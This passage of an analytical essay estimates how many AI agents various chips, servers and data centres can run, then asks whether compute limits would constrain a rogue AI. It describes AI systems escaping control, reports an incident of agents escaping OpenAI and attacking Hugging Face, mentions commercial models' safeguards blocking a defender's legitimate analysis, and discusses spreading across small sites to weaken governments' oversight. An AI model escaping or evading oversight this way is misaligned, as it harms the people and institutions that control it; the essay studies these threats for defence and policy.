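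Ordinary memory is also a limited substitute for the fast cache. It works best when it is 1.5 to 3 times as large as that cache, because it usually holds a copy of everything in it. On H200s, which have less memory than B200s, delays became unreasonably long when many sessions relied on ordinary memory at once.

### From the arithmetic limit to measured output

An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), or about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Suppose the server reaches 30% of that speed with a model that has 100 billion active parameters:

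- tokens per second = 8 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ÷ (2 × 100 billion) = 24,000

That comes to about 14 billion tokens a week. If a week of one person's work takes a billion tokens, the server could do the work of about 14 people.

With 95% of the tokens cached, the same arithmetic supports 20 times as much work, or about 290 people's.

But memory speed keeps real servers far below the arithmetic limit. In tests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request, SemiAnalysis measured 548 to 867 tokens per second per H200 with Kimi K2 models. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. At those rates, eight H200s would process 4,400 to 6,900 tokens per second. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, the estimate under the 30% assumption would be about 74,000.

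At the measured rates, the eight chips process 2.7 to 4.2 billion tokens a week. A billion-token job that is 95% cached has 50 million tokens to process in full, so the chips could handle 53 to 84 such jobs a week. However, the test requests were much shorter than an agent's history, so they put less strain on memory.

AgentX measures agent traffic directly. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* gives an AgentX figure of 5,534 tokens per second per chip on H200s. With fixed requests of 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, SemiAnalysis measured 311 to 344 for the same model and chip. The 16-fold difference suggests that the AgentX totals include cached input, as AISI's token budgets do. If so, the AgentX totals can be compared with AISI's budgets without a further correction for caching.

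The table converts the AgentX results to eight chips running all week. Its last three columns show how many people's work the chips could do if a week of human work takes a billion, 250 million or 80 million tokens. The two lower token counts are closer to what AISI's data suggest.

| Model and chips | Tokens per second | 1 billion per week | 250 million per week | 80 million per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
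| Kimi K3, eight H200s | 560 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 4 |
| GLM 5.3, eight H200s | 6,750 | 4 | 16 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight H200s | 44,300 | 27 | 107 | 335 |
| Kimi K3, eight B300s | 48,700 | 29 | 118 | 368 |

The first row shows eight H200s' share of a larger group, because Kimi K3 doesn't fit on eight. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* puts the model at only 70 tokens per second per H200. This is partly a software problem, as Quilici and colleagues write that neither Nvidia nor the developers of the serving program vLLM have focused on making Kimi K3 run well on that generation of chips. An owner who gathers enough old chips to load the largest model may therefore get less done than with a smaller model on one server.

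The GLM 5.3 result comes from a SemiAnalysis test that ran about 12 sessions at once at 8-bit precision. Using 4-bit weights would leave more room for caches, which might raise the output. The B300 figure assumes that each agent receives 50 tokens per second. The highest output across all the settings tested in SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* is 12,566 tokens per second per chip, about twice the B300 figure used here.

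A second benchmark gives a result in the same range. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding sessions of up to 200 turns and adds agents until the system becomes too slow. At least three quarters of requests must get text at a minimum speed, and 95% must start getting it within a set time. NVIDIA reports 1.4 agents per H200 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens per second, or about 11 agents on eight chips. If each agent works as fast as a person but for all 168 hours of the week, they do the work of about 47 people working 40-hour weeks.

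The H200 results are somewhat too high for an H100 server. Eight H100s can read about 27 TB per second from memory, compared with 38 TB for eight H200s, and they can't hold DeepSeek V4 Pro. Lowering the GLM 5.3 figures by 30% gives the work of 3 to 36 people. The Kimi K2 results, which don't account for the extra load of long histories, would support the work of a few hundred people at 250 million tokens a week each. All these figures assume that the agents can do the work, and failed attempts would lower the figures.

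### One agent or many?

An agent running alone uses very little of a server's computing capacity. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* reports that one agent on B300s received about 220 tokens per second from Kimi K3. Generating tokens at that speed takes 4.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, which is 0.3% of the rated speed of eight H100s, and B300s are faster than H100s.

Batching many agents together raises total output, but each agent gets its tokens more slowly. In one set of tests in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the output per chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

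A single agent can still do a lot of work. In coding sessions reported by Zhu and colleagues and by Smékal, models wrote 0.3% to 2.7% of the tokens they handled. In a billion-token job, an agent would therefore write 3.4 to 27 million tokens, which would take 4 to 34 hours at 220 tokens per second, or 19 hours to 6 days at 50 tokens per second. Running tools and reading new text would add to these times. So the server's owner can choose between finishing one job quickly and finishing many jobs more slowly.

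More machines would do little to speed up a single chain of thought, because the model writes its tokens one after another, and each token must pass through all the model's layers in order. Several chips can split the work within a layer, but they have to exchange results before the next layer can begin, which takes time however many chips share the work.

SemiAnalysis' measurements show how much time this coordination takes. GLM-5 has to fetch about 21 GB of parameters for each token at 4 bits. Eight B200s can together read 64 TB per second, enough for about 3,000 tokens per second. But with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the best result from ordinary serving software was 181 tokens per second, on a system that can connect 72 chips.

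TileRT, a program for running models, reached 340 tokens per second on eight B200s, even though it used 8-bit parameters, which take twice as much data to fetch as 4-bit ones. Ordinary software launches thousands of small programs on the chip one after another. TileRT combines all the steps of generating text into one program that runs continuously, which removes much of the waiting. It serves only one request at a time, and its developers have to adapt it to each new model, so it suits an owner with one urgent task.

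Specialised chips can go further. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 GB of very fast memory on it. But buying faster chips is different from adding more of the same kind. Memory bandwidth on Nvidia's chips has risen two- to threefold with each generation, but the delay before data starts to arrive hasn't improved, according to SemiAnalysis.

### From a graphics card to the largest data centre

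Agents working on separate jobs don't need to exchange data, so 100 servers can run about 100 times as many agents as one. Connecting chips more closely sometimes adds a little output per chip. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* puts output per chip 32% higher on rack-scale GB300 systems than on B300 servers. But Quilici and colleagues found that on MiniMax M3, ordinary B200 and B300 servers produced more per dollar than the rack-scale systems.

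The table assumes that a week of human work takes 250 million tokens. The server row uses the GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro results on H200s, and the rows for larger systems scale up that estimate in proportion to their chips.

| Hardware | Power | Person-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One consumer graphics card (RTX 5090) | 0.6 kW | 2 to 9, on easier tasks |
| One server with eight chips | 12 kW | 16 to 107 |
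| 1,000 chips | 1.5 MW | 2,000 to 13,000 |
| 100,000 chips | 145 MW | 200,000 to 1.3 million |
| Colossus 2, largest data centre | 946 MW | 3 to 20 million |

Every figure falls by a factor of four if a week's work takes a billion tokens, and rises about threefold if it takes 80 million. The power figures for the server and clusters use Epoch AI's estimate of 1,453 watts per H100 or H200, which includes the chip's share of the server and other computing equipment but not cooling. The power figure for the graphics card leaves out the rest of the computer.

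Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026) lists the RTX 5090 graphics card as having 32 GB of memory and a rated speed of 209.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits, which leaves about 18 GB for a cache and other working data. At 30% of its rated speed, the card could process about 1,160 input tokens per second, a figure that is calculated rather than measured.

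Suppose the card writes 50 tokens per second for one agent. A 250-million-token job with 95% of its tokens cached would then take 8 to 39 hours of reading and writing, depending on how much the agent writes. If running tools takes up 60% of the job's total time, as Zhu and colleagues found, the job takes 19 to 97 hours, so the card finishes about two to nine such jobs a week. A model this small probably couldn't complete a week-long project, so it would process the same number of tokens across many short tasks instead.

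Epoch AI (2026) estimated in November that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. In September, Epoch AI estimated the power of the site's computing equipment at 946 MW, so the site may have grown between the two estimates. Running 1.5 million actual H100s would take about 2,200 MW. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, and their advantage is even larger when running agents.

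Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per GB300 in the AgentPerf test, 41 times as many as per H200. Li's calculation for Epoch AI gave only an eightfold advantage. The results may differ partly because Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, whereas Artificial Analysis set up the H200s and warns that they may have more room for improvement. DeepSeek V4 Pro also leaves little of an H200 server's memory free for caches.

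NVIDIA's figures of 61,400 agents per megawatt on GB300s and 2,600 on H200s include only the power used by the chips and their memory. If we include the rest of the computing equipment, using Epoch AI's power estimates, they fall to about 26,000 and 960. At those rates, a 946 MW data centre full of GB300s could run about 25 million agents at once, compared with about 900,000 on H200s. The last row of the table scales up from H200 results, so it is probably too low for a site with newer chips.

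### How far behind are the models that fit?

Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison used two sets of exam-style questions, a combined index and people's votes on chatbot answers. In July 2025, for example, EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, close to the 75% OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier. The best model at the time, Grok 4, scored 87%.

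Epoch AI's data end in August 2025, and small models may lag further behind than their benchmark scores indicate. None of the four measures tests long agentic tasks. If the length of tasks the best models can do doubles every four months, as Rein guesses, a model 6 to 12 months behind can do tasks only a third to an eighth as long. A small model could do worse if it is better at answering questions than at carrying out projects.

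More recent figures cover open-weight models of any size, most of which need a server. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general ability. In October, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in hacking. The top open-weight model in that comparison was GLM 5.3, which fits on one H100 server at 4 bits.

The choice of test also affects these estimates. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, across 17 benchmarks. If models that run on a single graphics card also lag four months more on private tests, they are 10 to 16 months behind.

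An owner can also buy workstation cards, which fall between a gaming card and a server of data-centre chips. Helix's *SGLang vs DwarfStar vs vLLM+DSpark* describes one with 96 GB of memory that costs about $8,500. Two of them can hold DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller relative of V4 Pro that takes up about 164 GB at 4 bits. Helix's server has eight, which cost about $68,000 in total and provide 768 GB of memory, more than eight H100s have. It could hold GLM 5.3 or Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits with over 250 GB left for caches.

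## Does the need for run-time compute make a rogue AI less dangerous?

The need for run-time compute makes a rogue AI less dangerous if the AI needs a large workforce, but it helps much less if the AI needs to solve one hard problem or keep a few dozen agents at work. Matching the work of a million people would take tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, whereas one or two servers could handle a single week-long problem within a month, even if it took a hundred times as many tokens as it would today.

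The question assumes that an AI can keep itself running on hardware outside anyone's control, and the evidence for that is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two 2025 studies on whether AI systems can replicate on their own. It rates one as weak evidence for this ability and the other as weak evidence against it. Neither study showed an AI sustaining itself without human help against realistic obstacles. In July 2026, AI agents escaped OpenAI's control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. But OpenAI was testing these models, so the incident is poor evidence of what an AI could do with only a few servers of its own.

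### Fewer copies and less profit

If each task takes 100 times more inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the system. Ord argues that each tenfold increase in inference can also raise the cost of using the system up to tenfold, so the first human-level systems may cost more than the people they could replace. Policymakers could then see demonstrations of such systems, and safety researchers could study them, before they had much effect on society.

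A rogue AI that had to fund itself would need its copies to earn more than they cost to run. By the earlier estimates, a server with eight H200 chips does the work of 16 to 107 people. Running it costs about $2,700 a week at $2 per chip-hour, and its work would be worth $77,000 to $514,000 a week at an engineer's rate of $120 an hour. If each task took 100 times as much compute, the server would replace about one person at best, and its work would be worth $770 to $5,100 a week, which might not cover the cost of running it.

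Even without the hundredfold increase, these figures overstate the profit. Lawful companies can sell the same kind of work, often using newer chips, and competition from them would keep prices far below an engineer's rate.

Chips could also become more expensive. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that smarter models will push up the price of hardware by earning more from it. He estimates that if a truly human-level software engineer could run on one H100, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times its current price (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 467*). Anyone who wanted chips would then have to outbid lawful users who could earn just as much from them. Patel expects this to end once robots take over much of the supply chain.

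There are early signs of such pressure. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), GPU-hour prices had risen around 30% in 2026 as of May. In its analysis of a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI expects the best models to become more expensive to use, especially for agents with long contexts, while smaller, cheaper models quickly catch up with today's best. Higher chip prices would therefore slow a rogue AI's growth but wouldn't reduce what it could do on machines it already had.

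### What weights are worth without chips

Ord also argues that higher running costs make stolen weights less valuable. If a company spends as much on running a model as on training it, a thief who copies the weights avoids half the total cost. If running costs then rise 100-fold, the thief avoids only about 1%. Open-weight models likewise become less useful to their users and less worrying as a way for dangerous abilities to spread. Ord expects both effects to be moderate.

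The argument assumes that training compute stays near GPT-5's level while inference per task grows 100-fold. The evidence so far doesn't match this well. Training runs have probably kept growing, and the cost of agents' successful runs on METR's software tasks has not trended upward relative to the cost of human work.

Ord's point about theft also applies mainly to someone who wants to run a stolen model at scale. A rogue AI needs its weights no matter how much they cost to run. Higher inference costs would make chips the scarcer resource, but they wouldn't hinder an AI that had enough chips for its purpose.

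### Defenders have more hardware

A rogue AI would face people and companies that can run similar models on far more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was operating worldwide at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI used about 1.7 million. A rogue AI running on a server with eight H100s would have one two-millionth of the world total. If just 0.1% of the world's AI compute went to defence, the defenders would have 2,000 times as much compute as the rogue AI.

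Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a lead of this kind tends to last. Their model concerns training, but similar reasoning applies to running AI:

- performance = f(investment), where f improves over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better

As f improves, a given level of performance takes less investment, so more people can reach it. The same investment also buys higher performance, so the largest investors move ahead too. They lose this advantage only if performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little to gain from further investment.

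Suppose a rogue AI has a fixed set of machines and can obtain better models as they appear. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the machines can do nine times as much of the same work after two years. But if the world's AI compute also triples every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, the machines' share of the total falls to a ninth of what it was. Efficiency gains therefore help the AI reach a goal that takes a fixed amount of work, but not compete with defenders, who benefit from the same gains and also keep adding chips.

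*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) argues that to secure a system, defenders must spend more tokens finding its flaws than attackers spend exploiting them. It draws on AISI's test of Mythos, an Anthropic model, on a simulated network called The Last Ones. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, which cost about $12,500, and AISI saw no sign that the models had stopped improving. A later AISI study found that two of five models had levelled off by 100 million tokens.

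The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, rejects the comparison between using AI to find software flaws and proof of work, the system in which cryptocurrency miners compete through raw computation. He argues that a miner who keeps computing will eventually find a valid result, whereas a model searching for flaws eventually runs out of new ideas, and after that only a more intelligent model helps. Better models and earlier access to them would then matter more than the number of chips.

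AISI's tests of open-weight models fit this objection fairly well. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11 of 32, on average, and then stalled. A 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cheaper tokens didn't make up for the difference in ability, at least within 100 million tokens. AISI can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan.

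Defenders generally have the better models too. AISI found that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes, found that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, was still well below the best models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts. The network was vulnerable by design, and the testers had already given the model access to it. An AI that escaped with the weights of a leading unreleased model wouldn't have this handicap, but it would need enough memory to load them.

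Each defender may also have little compute, even if the total is large. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute use less than half of the world's supply, and the rest is spread among many other users. If 100,000 organisations shared the 0.1% for defence equally, each would have about a sixth of a chip, or a fiftieth of what the rogue AI's server has. Organisations can partly solve this by working together. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* suggests that companies could pay to secure the open-source software they all use, though widely used software is also a more valuable target.

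The attack on Hugging Face shows that defenders can face obstacles other than a shortage of chips. The company first noticed the attack with the help of AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack data, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2 on its own hardware. Agents running on the model analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days, which the company said let it match the attacker's speed.

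### How much hardware does each goal need?

The table assumes that one server can do the work of 16 to 107 people, based on 250 million tokens for a week of human work. The last column shows how many servers each goal would need if every task took 100 times as many tokens.

| Goal | Servers needed today | Servers needed with 100 times more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One 40-hour problem, solved within a month | 1 | 1 to 2 |
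| Steady work of 10 people | 1 | 10 to 63 |
| Work of a million people | 9,300 to 63,000 | 930,000 to 6.3 million |

These figures apply only to work that the agents can do and that can be divided among many agents or attempts.

### One hard problem

Ord makes an exception for people who want high performance on a few tasks and don't need to run a model at scale. Inference scaling may increase the risk of misuse by these people, because more models can reach the required level by using more compute at run time. In one of Ord's examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference to match a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Someone might be able to afford that for a single important task, though nobody could for every request.

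On one server, however, a 10,000-fold increase in tokens is impractical for a long problem. At 250 million tokens, a 40-hour problem would take the server 1.6 to 10.3 hours. With 100 times as many tokens, it would take about 6.5 to 43 days, and with 10,000 times as many, 1.8 to 12 years.

An agent without a deadline could wait six weeks, and perhaps even several years. But in the meantime, someone else might solve the problem, or defenders might fix the weakness the agent was looking for. Better models would also shorten the work, if the agent could get them. If the compute needed for a job fell to a third each year, a job that takes 12 years today would take 16 months on a model released two years from now.

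Waiting doesn't help if the model can't solve the problem with any amount of inference. So for a single problem, the model's ability is usually a tighter limit than the number of chips.

Having more hardware also helps defenders less here, because they may not know which problem the AI is working on. They could use their own models to find and fix weaknesses first. Pilz and colleagues recommend this for cybersecurity, but warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour attackers so strongly that defences are inadequate even with better models.

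### Steady work by a small group

Small groups of people can do serious damage. The US Justice Department has linked the hacking group Scattered Spider to more than 100 network intrusions and over $100 million in ransom payments. According to Uren, security firms believe that two to four key members drove its activities. Those members recruited others from a larger community for each attack, but the total workforce was still nowhere near thousands of people.

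One server can already do more work than such a core group, if its agents can do the tasks. The hackers relied heavily on deceiving people, which AISI's token measurements don't cover. Compute would become a real constraint if each task took 100 times more tokens, because the work of ten people would then require 10 to 63 servers.

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a RAND study, suggests that some harmful campaigns need even less computing power. It simulated the needs of campaigns involving disinformation, fraudulent emails, cloned voices and fake images, all based on historical cases. Nearly all could run on consumer-grade hardware. Ten Nvidia V100s, data-centre chips that are several generations old, would provide more computing power than the highest estimate for any campaign.

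These estimates assume that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for the job. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proven this, but expects them to be good enough soon if they aren't already. Among more than 5,000 open models, the size needed to reach one fixed benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year, though such scores may overstate what small models can do.

The study also covers misuse by humans, who would choose the goal, judge the results and change the plan when something failed. A rogue AI would have to do all this itself, which would take more tokens and probably a more capable model. The RAND result is therefore good evidence that producing the content takes little compute, but weaker evidence that an AI could run a whole campaign on the same hardware.

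Puri considers the objection that limits on compute would keep such campaigns small. More compute does allow more harm from mass surveillance or swarms of automated drones, but a modest scale may be enough for other threats. One of the simulated disinformation campaigns matches the scale of a real one, with roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts, that some researchers think influenced the Brexit vote. Lowering the limits to catch such small workloads would also affect lawful users, because every business and academic workload in the comparison needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns.

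Relative compute matters more for steady work than for a single problem. A months-long campaign gives defenders time to notice it, study its methods and respond with better models. But they may lack the money or staff to do so, and Puri warns that even a large advantage in compute may not be enough where attack is much easier than defence.

### Millions of copies

Compute directly limits any plan that depends on outnumbering people. Doing the work of a million people would take about 75,000 to 500,000 H200s, or 0.5% to 3% of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025. The computing equipment alone would draw roughly 110 to 730 megawatts. If each task took 100 times as many tokens, the plan would need 7.5 to 50 million chips, between half and three times the world's total at that time.

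If efficiency gains cut the compute needed to a third each year, the same million people's work would take 8,300 to 56,000 chips after two years. Newer chips would reduce the number further. But if the AI's success depended on outnumbering the agents that people run, a million copies would help it less each year, because lawful users would be adding agents too.

A rogue AI wouldn't need all its chips in one place. Training works best with the chips together in one data centre, while inference can more easily be spread over many locations. Ord concludes that inference scaling would make it harder for governments to oversee AI by watching the largest data centres, and would probably make checks on cloud customers and export controls on chips less effective. Small facilities in several countries could run as many agents as one large site with the same total hardware, as long as the agents worked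 on separate jobs.

But spreading the work out doesn't reduce the total hardware needed, and every site needs enough memory to load the whole model. One server can do the work of a small group of people, so using several sites would mainly make the AI less dependent on any one of them. To do the work of a million people, it would still need at least 9,300 servers, or more than 900 sites with ten servers each.

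AI companies already have enough chips to run models on that scale. In a 2024 forum debate, *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, one participant argued that while self-replicating models struggled to survive, people would be deliberately running millions of others, some possibly misaligned and many doing sensitive work, and that these seemed the greater concern. They wouldn't be rogue as long as their operators could control them, but their operators would already be supplying their compute, so a shortage wouldn't hold them back.
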